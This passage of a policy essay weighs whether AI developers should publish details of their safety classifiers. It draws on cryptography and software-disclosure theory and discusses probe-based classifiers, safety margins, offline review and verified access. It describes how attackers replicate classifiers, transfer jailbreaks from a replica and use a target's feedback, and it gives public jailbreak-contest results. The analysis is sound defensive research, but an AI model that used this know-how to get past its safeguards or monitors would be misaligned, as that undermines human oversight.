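| Nemotron-3.5-Safety (4B) | Nvidia | Task only | 80.2 |
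| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Meta | Task only | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | Google | Task only | 65.6 |

The top five are within four points of one another, but evidence from other models suggests that they are not interchangeable. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three open classifiers to judge answers from AI systems that look up documents before replying. Llama Guard flagged 14 percent of the answers, ShieldGemma 17 percent and WildGuard 20 percent. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard but 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma.

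Based on those figures, if ShieldGemma were the closed target and Llama Guard the stand-in, they would agree on roughly 86 percent of answers. But Llama Guard would miss around half of the answers that ShieldGemma flags, which would make it a bad replica by almost any standard.

Rankings also vary between tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 models on 79,331 samples of content such as hate speech, threats and health misinformation. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model caught 83.97 percent of the harmful content, more than any other model, while larger models, including Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, missed up to 75 percent. In the table above, however, gpt-oss-safeguard trails Alibaba's model by less than three points. Artificial Analysis, which ran its own comparison in partnership with Nvidia, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating these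 models.

Some newer open-weight safety models can at least take instructions. Nemotron-3.5-Safety accepts a written policy, and Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no policy questions in plain language. A replica builder could give Shieldstral the pharmacology student's question about snake venom and ask whether it concerns toxicology (presumably yes) or seeks help with a weapon (presumably no). Anthropic's actual rule is narrower than the first test and broader than the second, and the builder can't learn it from Shieldstral.

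A developer's name doesn't reliably indicate a model's ancestry, and models with shared ancestry are more likely to share weaknesses. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Nvidia built one of its Nemotron safety models from Google's Gemma and trained it on reasoning generated by Alibaba's Qwen3. A closed classifier could have a similarly mixed background. If it was built from a public model, "task only" might understate how closely it is related to some open classifier, and only its developer would know.

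### Who gains from a release

Small platforms have the clearest need for open safety models, because few can afford to label thousands of examples for every rule they enforce. OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million non-profit formed by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. In October 2026, ROOST and the company Musubi published a guide to choosing among such models. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, warn against models that ignore a community's policies, or that are so slow or expensive that a platform can check only a fraction of its content.

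Researchers can test an open model as heavily as they like without risking an account ban. *TRACE* (2026) evaluated 18 safety models and checked whether those that explain their verdicts, including gpt-oss-safeguard, cite the right evidence in the text. Open weights also let outsiders confirm faults that developers admit. Astroware reported that its smaller prompt classifier wrongly flagged 68.5 percent of safe prompts in a group of Indian languages, compared with 22.1 percent in English on the same benchmark. Speakers of those languages can check whether a later version is better. With a closed classifier, they would have to rely on the developer's claims or probe the live service.

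The main worry is that attackers can practise on a released model, so McKenzie and colleagues advise against releasing close relatives of a safeguard. OpenAI nonetheless released gpt-oss-safeguard, a close relative of its closed tool, Safety Reasoner. The technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard discloses a possible weak point. In one test of whether a user's message could override the model's instructions, the larger version resisted 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the general model it came from. OpenAI doesn't report this test for Safety Reasoner, so neither researchers nor attackers can tell whether the closed tool has the same problem.

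An imitator could have used an ordinary open model instead, so the release's benefit to them should be measured as the improvement over gpt-oss-120b. That was 13.8 points on the internal test and about 2.5 on each public one. Platforms got the same improvement, but it is more useful to them because these tests measure what they need, which is correct labels under their own policy. An imitator needs to reproduce OpenAI's decisions under OpenAI's policy, including the mistakes, and still doesn't have that policy.

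On this evidence, releasing gpt-oss-safeguard was probably worthwhile, but OpenAI could strengthen the case by checking whether its open and closed models share errors. Two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, and keeping the policy secret would not hide them. Before a release like this, a developer can run both models on the same harmful requests and count how many of the open model's misses the closed model shares. If the proportion is high, the developer can retrain one of the models on different data before the release.

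Developers can also restrict who gets the model. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It is free, but only to organizations that OpenAI approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review and report what the classifier finds because the material is sensitive. OpenAI (2026) did, however, publish a model card covering the classifier's architecture, data, test results and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives organizations, for the first time, the critical information they need to use such a system as effectively as possible.

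## Whether secrecy protects a safeguard

A good replica is a weak reason for secrecy if attackers could have built it without the developer's documents. The argument for secrecy assumes that attackers learn something from publication that they would not have learned anyway (premise 4), and that the resulting harm exceeds the benefit of publishing (premise 5). Cryptographers have dealt with both questions since the nineteenth century, and they usually advise assuming that the enemy knows everything about a system except one small secret.

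### A secret that is cheap to change

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the article's six requirements. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Another is that keys must be easy to communicate, remember and change. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

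The principle works because a cipher separates the method from the key. The method is the procedure for scrambling a message, and millions of people may use the same one for decades. The key is a number that the sender and receiver share. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so someone who knew the method and tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. They couldn't tell from a wrong guess how close it was. Users can replace a leaked key in a moment, but after a secret method leaks, they have to invent a new one and replace everyone's equipment.

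Kerckhoffs's principle advises designers to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works, but it doesn't require them to publish it. An army can follow the principle and still keep the method secret as an extra obstacle. Petitcolas also applies the principle to security systems in general, saying that every secret is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

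### Looking for the key in a classifier

A developer can keep a safety classifier's constitution, training examples, parameters and threshold secret. Any one of these can serve as a cryptographic key does only if the developer can replace it easily, the replacement forces attackers to start again, and the classifier still resists attackers who know everything else.

The threshold is the easiest part of a safeguard to change, but the developer has little room to move it. It has to be high enough to avoid blocking too many customers and low enough to stop dangerous requests, so an attacker can guess roughly where it is.

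The parameters are a better candidate for the secret key, since Anthropic can retrain a classifier quickly. But a new cipher key turns the same message into unrelated text, whereas a classifier retrained on the same examples still behaves like the old one in many ways. Similarly, Jagielski and colleagues' separately trained copies agreed on two-thirds of the misleading images.

This difference between ciphers and classifiers is hard to remove. A cipher's users can pick any key at random because all keys work equally well, but a classifier's developer must choose a version that blocks requests for help with a weapon and allows a pharmacology student's question about snake venom. Attackers also need only one request that gets through, not the classifier's parameters, and they learn something from each failure.

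So no part of a classifier is a key in the full sense. The parameters come closest, but only if the developer also changes the training data or the design when it retrains.

A text watermark has a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will leave a hidden pattern in their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Claude normally uses a random number to choose between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey" to describe the weather. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on the key and the few preceding words. The result looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it.

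Suppose, as a simplification, that a passage contains 20 choices between two equally good words and that Claude's text always matches the key. Another writer's text would match all 20 by luck about one time in a million. With only five choices, this would happen one time in 32, which is why detection works poorly on short passages.

Anthropic names its watermarking method, a version of the SynthID-Text technique that Google DeepMind published in 2024, but keeps the key secret. It could presumably switch to a new key for future text easily. A secret key can work here because the choice between words such as "overcast" and "grey" is arbitrary, unlike the choice between blocking and answering a request. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes the watermark, and no choice of key could prevent that.

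### When openness helps both sides equally

Programmers have a similar dispute about source code. Supporters of open code expect outsiders to find its flaws and get them fixed, while opponents expect attackers to find them first. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from how testing works. Testers find the obvious flaws early. A flaw that shows up in one test in 100 will almost never survive 1,000 tests, while a flaw that shows up in one test in a million almost always will. After t hours of testing and fixing, most of the remaining danger therefore comes from flaws that take about t hours to find, and the chance of hitting one in the next hour is roughly:

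> Chance of failure per hour ≈ K ÷ t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1 and testers have spent 10,000 hours, an equally skilled attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Now suppose the vendor hides the code, making flaws five times as hard to find. If the testers had the code but the attacker doesn't, the attacker will need about 50,000 hours. But if the testers also worked without the code from the start, their 10,000 hours were equivalent to only 2,000 hours with it, so the attacker will need about 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 hours.

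An AI developer is in a mixed position, because its own staff test the safeguards with full access and outsiders test them without it. With K equal to 1, and secrecy making flaws λ times as hard to find, Anderson's model gives:

> Attacker's hours per flaw, closed system = λ × inside testing + outside testing
>
> Attacker's hours per flaw, open system = inside testing + outside testing

With λ at 5, 2,000 hours of staff testing and 10,000 hours of outside testing, an attacker needs 20,000 hours against the closed system and 12,000 against the open one. The closed system is safer in this example because secrecy preserves the staff's head start. The open system would be safer only if openness raised outside testing above 18,000 hours. Anderson expects outsiders to do most of the testing in commercial software, where tens of thousands of people may try a product before its release. Far fewer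 people test a biology classifier and report what they find, so secrecy probably helps a closed safeguard more than it helps an operating system.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one immediately. The model also implies that testing gradually uses up the important flaws, which is its most doubtful feature when applied to a classifier. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will find some flaw after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove only about 1,000 flaws, so the next attacker will need about 1,001 hours.

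People can phrase a harmful request in more ways than anyone could test, so a classifier may have too many jailbreaks for finding and fixing them one at a time to do much good. Anderson reports that the security researcher Eric Rescorla used similar reasoning to argue that disclosing and fixing software flaws may do net harm, because patched software becomes barely harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. The concern about unpatched software applies less to AI companies, which can update their classifiers without waiting for customers to install anything.

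When flaws are related, discovering one can lead to many others. Banks protected cash machine PINs with specialized processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had examined in about 20 years. Researchers published attacks on these processors in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson judges that the technology became largely ineffective. Because the design was obscure, this testing happened only after banks everywhere depended on the processors.

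Anderson also gives a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on how many flaws outsiders find. In his experience, vendors often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. He once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and its departments spent the whole time arguing over which of them was to blame.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, asks why armies hide their defenses when programmers say there is no security through obscurity. One of his examples is a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but anyone who survives the fall or sees it happen will walk around the pit next time and can post its location on the internet. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. A hidden camera can stay secret after that, because trespassers can pass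 it many times without learning that it is there.

A safeguard stack contains both kinds of defense. The live classifier resembles the pit, since users can tell each time it blocks a request, and another attempt costs a few cents. Users may never notice offline review, which makes it more like the camera. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for the rules of offline review than for anything users can observe about the live classifier.

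Swire adds that defenders can recreate the conditions of a first attack by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. Retraining a classifier can have the same effect, but only to the extent that it moves the classifier's weak points.

Swire developed these ideas into a model in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model classifies a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table shows the four combinations, with an example of a safeguard detail that might belong in each.

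| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: an output classifier exists | Open source: the classifier blocks too many harmless questions in one language |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: what offline review looks for | Information sharing: a jailbreak that still works |

According to Swire, disclosure helps less in a military setting, where defenders can recognize one another and a chain of command can order improvements. It helps more when many separate users need the information and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. Closed AI safeguards share features of both settings. Attackers can probe them as easily and often as they can probe software, but a single company runs them and can strengthen them without telling anyone. Publication mostly helps defenders elsewhere, as it helped Astroware build HaloGuard.

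The model is least useful for the hardest decisions, where a disclosure would help both sides a lot and somebody has to estimate which side it would help more. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the paper but calls the model only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks each factor as high or low instead of giving it a number. Meeting that objection would require numerical estimates. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objects to treating disclosure as all or nothing, since people who favor it don't want to reveal every last detail. That objection is correct, and a developer can meet it by judging each detail separately.

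### Why software may be a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the internet delivers it to everyone. Misuse of AI often exploits something harder to repair. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

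Shevlane and Dafoe discuss premise 4 under the name "counterfactual possession". Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, and either would reduce the harm of publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. If everyone reasoned that way, everything would be published, so researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

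Publication most helps people in the so-called "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a safeguard, that probably excludes an amateur who couldn't follow a paper on classifier design and a government laboratory that could work out the same facts by probing the safeguard. It would include a capable hobbyist who breaks safeguards.

Knowledge about a defense can also help an attack. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a system that writes and detects fake news, found that when their detector filtered out the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis leaves out other benefits of publishing,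 such as scientific progress and holding AI laboratories to account.

This conclusion applies less well to safeguards, mainly because Shevlane and Dafoe had a different kind of publication in mind. A text generator gives attackers a new ability to use against the public, whereas a description of a classifier concerns software that one company can change centrally. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to deal with a vulnerability in one to ten days. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria, such a flaw is more like a flaw in a website than like people's trust in a familiar voice.

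But they also ask whether a weakness is superficial or fundamental to a system. Anthropic allows weeks or months for attacks that reveal fundamental vulnerabilities and might require a new architecture. The lessons from software therefore apply fairly well to a classifier's superficial flaws but poorly to its fundamental ones.

### A test for one detail

These theories suggest a simple calculation for any detail that a developer is thinking of publishing:

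> Expected harm = chance that attackers would not otherwise learn it × rise in their chance of success × loss if they succeed

The gain in scrutiny can take the same form:

> Expected gain = chance that publication leads someone to find a flaw the developer would have missed × fall in attackers' chance of success once the developer fixes it × loss if they succeed

The table applies both formulas to two details. All of the numbers are invented, and the loss is $1 billion throughout.

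| | An output classifier exists | The classifier's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers would not otherwise learn it | 1% | 90% |
| Rise in their chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| **Expected harm** | **$10,000** | **$18 million** |
| Chance that someone finds a flaw the developer would have missed | 1% | 20% |
| Fall in attackers' chance of success after the fix | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
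| **Expected gain** | **$100,000** | **$2 million** |

Almost anyone who sees a few replies break off in the middle can guess that an output classifier exists, and knowing this helps them little. On these numbers, the developer should publish that the classifier exists. That would change only if there were more than a 10 percent chance that attackers would not otherwise find out.

The training set is different because hardly anyone could learn its contents any other way, and an attacker could use it to train a close replica. Outsiders would also learn a lot from it, including which topics the developer forgot. But the expected harm of publication is nine times the gain. The developer should withhold the training set unless publishing it would raise attackers' chance of success by less than about 0.22 percentage points.

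The size of the loss cancels out of the comparison because it multiplies both sides. A developer can't justify secrecy just by saying that a biological attack would be terrible, since that also makes it more valuable to find flaws in the safeguard. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that greater potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. The size of the loss matters more when the benefit of publishing is something other than finding flaws, such as sparing customers confusion, because that benefit doesn't grow with the danger.

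Most details fall between these two examples. One is the list of topics that a classifier covers, though publishing it would probably increase attackers' success only slightly, since documents reduced the number of labels the imaginary prober in the earlier example needed by only about a third. Exact error rates on public test sets are harder to judge because they help both imitators and reviewers.

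The most important number in the test, the rise in attackers' success, is also the hardest to estimate. The chance that attackers would stay ignorant of a detail falls over time, so a detail may be worth keeping secret for six months but not for three years. Judging details one at a time can also mislead, because two facts that are harmless separately may help attackers when combined. A developer should therefore also run the test on the new detail together with everything it has already published.

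### The public challenge

Numbers for the test are scarce, but a public contest gives some idea of how hard a partly known safeguard is to beat. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype of its classifiers by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four of them went on to answer all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 hours on average. Even after they had answers to seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours.

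Sharma and colleagues had just published their constitutions, so anyone, including the participants, could read roughly what the classifiers had learned to block. Skilled participants still needed about a working week to find a jailbreak that worked on every question. This counts against premise 4 as it applies to the written rules, or at least against the idea that knowing the rules makes a classifier easy to beat.

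A grader scored the participants' answers, and they needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question. A real attacker has no such grader and may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The successful answers also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model would give, although Anthropic says this is probably in large part because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

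The result is limited evidence about secrecy because every participant could read the same documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Some of the other 335 people presumably lost interest, so the four successes, or 1.2 percent, understate what determined attackers could do. Fifty hours isn't much for a group willing to spend months on a weapon. Those hours matter more when the company makes repairs quickly, because a jailbreak that it notices and fixes within ten days won't last through a project of that length.

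### What testers did with secret details

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested safeguards with far more information than the public has. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them prototypes of its classifiers before deployment, versions of its models with different levels of protection, descriptions of the safeguard architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules. They could also see the classifiers' scores directly.

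Anthropic says the documents helped the testers concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that access to the scores let them refine their attacks and do more targeted research. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. One prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks, instead of patching the single example.

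OpenAI made a similar arrangement. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that between May and August 2025 the company gave the British institute safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal safety monitors. In separate work on OpenAI's systems, the American center reported two flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first considered them useless to an attacker, but the center's researchers showed that they were dangerous when combined with a known technique.

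The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from this access, including "non-public tooling and safeguard details". All three organizations had reasons to speak well of the partnership, and none has said how much longer the same discoveries would have taken without it. But their account is plausible and relevant to both premises.

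For premise 4, the testers' experience suggests that secret details would also help attackers, because information that leads a friendly expert to a weak spot would lead a hostile one there too. For premise 5, it shows that the details are valuable to reviewers. In Swire's model, this is the case where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The companies shared the information with a few trusted defenders instead of publishing it.

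The testers received everything together, so their success doesn't show which parts would be dangerous to publish. A published paper could never give an attacker some of the most useful parts, such as live scores and a model without safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues' experiment also suggests that direct feedback helps attackers, since their attacks succeeded about twice as often with feedback from the target as with a stand-in. If feedback helps attackers most, a developer gains more by guarding its scores and unprotected models than by guarding a general description of its architecture.

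The test also shows why selective sharing is attractive. If a few vetted reviewers see the training set from the earlier example, and the chance of a leak to attackers is 1 percent, the expected harm falls from $18 million to about $200,000. If the reviewers find even half of what the public would have found, the expected gain is still $1 million.

### PhotoDNA

Most AI safeguards are too new to show what happens when a company keeps a safeguard secret for many years. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is much older. It turns an image into a short signature and compares it with the signatures of known images of child sexual abuse. More than 150 organizations use it, and Microsoft has never officially published the algorithm.

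Athalye reports in *Inverting PhotoDNA* that by 2021 people had reverse-engineered the algorithm from public documents and someone had leaked a compiled version of the software. He thinks secrecy is probably why so few researchers had studied PhotoDNA before then. His work contradicted Microsoft's statement that nobody could use a signature to recreate an image, a claim that matters for the privacy of the people in the pictures.

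Checks on the system's accuracy took even longer. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that number to a 2019 report by Farid, which doesn't explain how he calculated it. As far as they know, nobody had since confirmed it independently and rigorously. From their own tests, they conclude that large-scale use would inevitably produce a substantial number of false positives. They notified Microsoft, which has been discussing the shortcomings with them.

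Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that the exact algorithm is still undisclosed. The secrecy may have hindered offenders for years, although nobody has measured by how much. But it also hindered honest researchers, who generally had to wait for a leak, while officials relied on an unexplained number. In terms of the test, attackers became more likely over the years to learn the algorithm anyway, and the harm from the lack of scrutiny grew as more organizations adopted the system.

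PhotoDNA is an imperfect guide to AI safeguards because hundreds of organizations share its signatures and can't easily replace them, whereas Anthropic can retrain a classifier that runs on its own service. The two cases are more alike in their performance claims, since AI developers also publish claims that outsiders often can't check. Microsoft could have had PhotoDNA's false positive rate tested years earlier without revealing the algorithm, because testers would only have needed to run it on a large collection of harmless images and count the matches.

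## Safeguards that stay strong when their design is known

No part of a safety classifier fully serves as a secret key, so a developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle needs safeguards that resist copying in some other way. A safeguard resists copying to the extent that knowing its design doesn't help an outsider reproduce its decisions or avoid their effects. A safeguard may prevent only one of these. For example, a thief who knows a cash machine's daily limit can predict which withdrawals it will refuse, but still can't take out more than the limit.

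AI developers already use several safeguards that keep at least some of their strength when their design is known. All of them burden honest users in some way, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a probe screens all traffic using the numbers that the guarded model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

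> Probability that the exchange is harmful = σ(weighted sum of the model's internal numbers + constant)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Computing the sum takes very little work because the model has already done most of the computation. For an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

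The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where an external classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

> Final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × external classifier's score

The formula is public, but only Anthropic can calculate its first term. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0, and an outsider has a perfect copy of the external classifier, which gives a certain exchange a score of −1. If the probe gives it 2, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks it. If the probe gives it 0.5, the final score is about −0.18 and the answer goes through. The outsider cannot tell which will happen without testing the exchange on the target system.

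Attackers could train their own probe on an open-weight model, or train an ordinary text classifier on the target probe's visible decisions. Either might predict most of those decisions, since it would learn to recognize much the same subject matter. But a text classifier would probably miss some of what the target probe catches. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a probe and an external classifier did, although all three had learned from similar data. Anthropic also says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output.

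The researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a weakness as high-risk if it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
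|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

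The evidence that the probe made the system harder to beat is weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, and one or none about 48 percent of the time, so the final system's lower rate could easily be luck. The researchers also note that experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody reported one for the final system, but the same experts might have found one if they had tried. The test also did not compare attackers who knew the design with attackers who did not, so it measures the system's strength without showing how well that strength survives publication.

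The final system would refuse few honest users on average. The researchers ran it on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and it would have refused one query in 2,000. The refusals are unevenly spread, however, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The figure is also a poor guide to Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a much larger safety margin.

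### How a safety margin contains small failures

The safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers would work just as well against someone who knew its exact width.

Anthropic describes cybersecurity requests as running from harmless through ambiguous to harmful. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, for example, because defenders and attackers both do it. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a margin of probably harmless requests next to them. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers therefore reaches only the requests in this margin.

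In a hypothetical example, requests are scored from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they are, with ambiguous requests starting at 0.5 and harmful ones at 0.7. The classifier blocks everything above 0.3. A jailbreak that makes each request look 0.15 less dangerous lets through requests up to 0.45, all of them harmless. A jailbreak would have to lower scores by at least 0.2 to let through any ambiguous requests, and by at least 0.4 to let through any harmful ones. If the classifier had no margin and blocked only requests above 0.5, the 0.15 jailbreak would let through ambiguous requests up to 0.65.

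This matters for replicas because a weakness that an attacker finds on a replica and confirms on the target may let them ask only harmless questions.

The arithmetic works only if jailbreaks shift every request's score by a similar, small amount, and some don't. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow jailbreak can unlock one specific harmful task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The margin protects against harmful requests that would otherwise narrowly escape detection, but it does little against a very dangerous request that is disguised well enough to get a low score.

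At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far was minor, though expert testers were still testing the model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the new model's cyber safeguards, after tests by two outside organizations and automated tests by the security company Gray Swan. These are a developer's judgments about its own product. They also cover the whole safeguard stack, so they can't show how much the margin contributed.

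Fable 5's safeguards greatly restricted honest users. Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions in several fields would go to an older model. Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty. Its post *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about a program for sharing powerful models with selected cyber defenders, calls it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough.

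Anthropic has since narrowed the set of requests it blocks. Fable 5.1 will look for software vulnerabilities, though requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model. The cyber safeguards should interrupt users of the company's coding tool about 60 percent less often per session. Blocking fewer requests also leaves a thinner safety margin. If the threshold in the example moved from 0.3 to 0.45, the small jailbreak would reach ambiguous requests. A developer can avoid this only by making the classifier better at telling requests apart, and Anthropic says its retrained biology classifier is better at this.

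### Review after the conversation

Offline review, like Swire's hidden camera, usually produces no output that an imitator can observe. A reviewer can also look for patterns across an account's history, whereas a simple replica judges each request on its own. For example, one question about a toxin may be innocent even if fifty from the same account in a month would not be.

Review can be useful against long projects even if it misses most harmful conversations. If it has a 10 percent chance of catching each one, someone who needs 30 of them has about a 96 percent chance of being caught at least once. Review is therefore suited to Anthropic's main worry in biology, an amateur who needs sustained help, but it does little against someone who needs a single answer. The calculation also assumes that each conversation has an independent chance of being caught. It fails if the attacker has found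 a disguise that reviewers always miss, or spreads the conversations over many accounts that nobody connects.

Honest users lose some privacy under this safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. After businesses objected to such requirements, Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them to develop an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage, automated monitoring runs on it there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This is much better for privacy, but it relies on customers to investigate their own people.

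There is little public evidence for offline review. Anthropic publishes reports on the threats it detects, but these reports can't show what the reviewers missed.

### Limits on suspicious accounts

Account checks make a replica harder to build because the same text can get different decisions from different accounts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards so that they block fewer legitimate requests. If new accounts get stricter treatment than established ones, a prober who opens new accounts will copy the stricter rule. Reading about the system won't fix this, because the prober would also need accounts with a good history.

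Bans limit the number of attempts. The imaginary prober described earlier needed about 1,690 labels to choose among a million possible rules. If the safeguard blocks half of those requests and the developer closes each account after 20 blocks, the prober needs 43 accounts. The same ban hampers an attacker who has prepared candidate jailbreaks on a replica. If 2 percent of those jailbreaks transfer, the attacker has only a one-in-three chance of a success in the 20 attempts before the account closes.

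A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open another account. Anthropic says that distillers, who train other models on Claude's output, often use thousands of fake accounts. Needing 43 accounts would not stop them. A developer can make new accounts harder to open by checking identities, or make them less useful, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 when it stopped new API accounts from using an editing feature that distillers had exploited.

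Both remedies burden legitimate users. Anthropic plans to extend the editing restriction to all accounts with future models, and expects a few customers will have to change their software. Identity checks would deter people who have good reasons for privacy. Security researchers and biologists are also more likely than most customers to trigger the safeguards, since their ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are designed to detect.

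### Verified access for professionals

Verified access deals with that last problem by giving vetted professionals a version of the service with fewer restrictions. Understanding or copying the classifiers doesn't help an outsider get approved, because approval depends on who the user is. Verified access also lets a developer keep the public safeguards strict without shutting out everyone who needs the blocked abilities.

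Anthropic runs two such programs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the Cyber Verification Program, which first reduced the safeguards on less powerful models for vetted defenders. By the release of Mythos 5.2, security teams could apply to use the company's strongest model. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place, so an approved biologist does not also get help with cyberattacks.

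People without approval lose little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2, the same model with the public safeguards, scored 74.6 percent. But they may be unable to use the model at all for work in the restricted fields. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists had to use its weaker Opus models while the company enrolled the first participants in the life sciences program.

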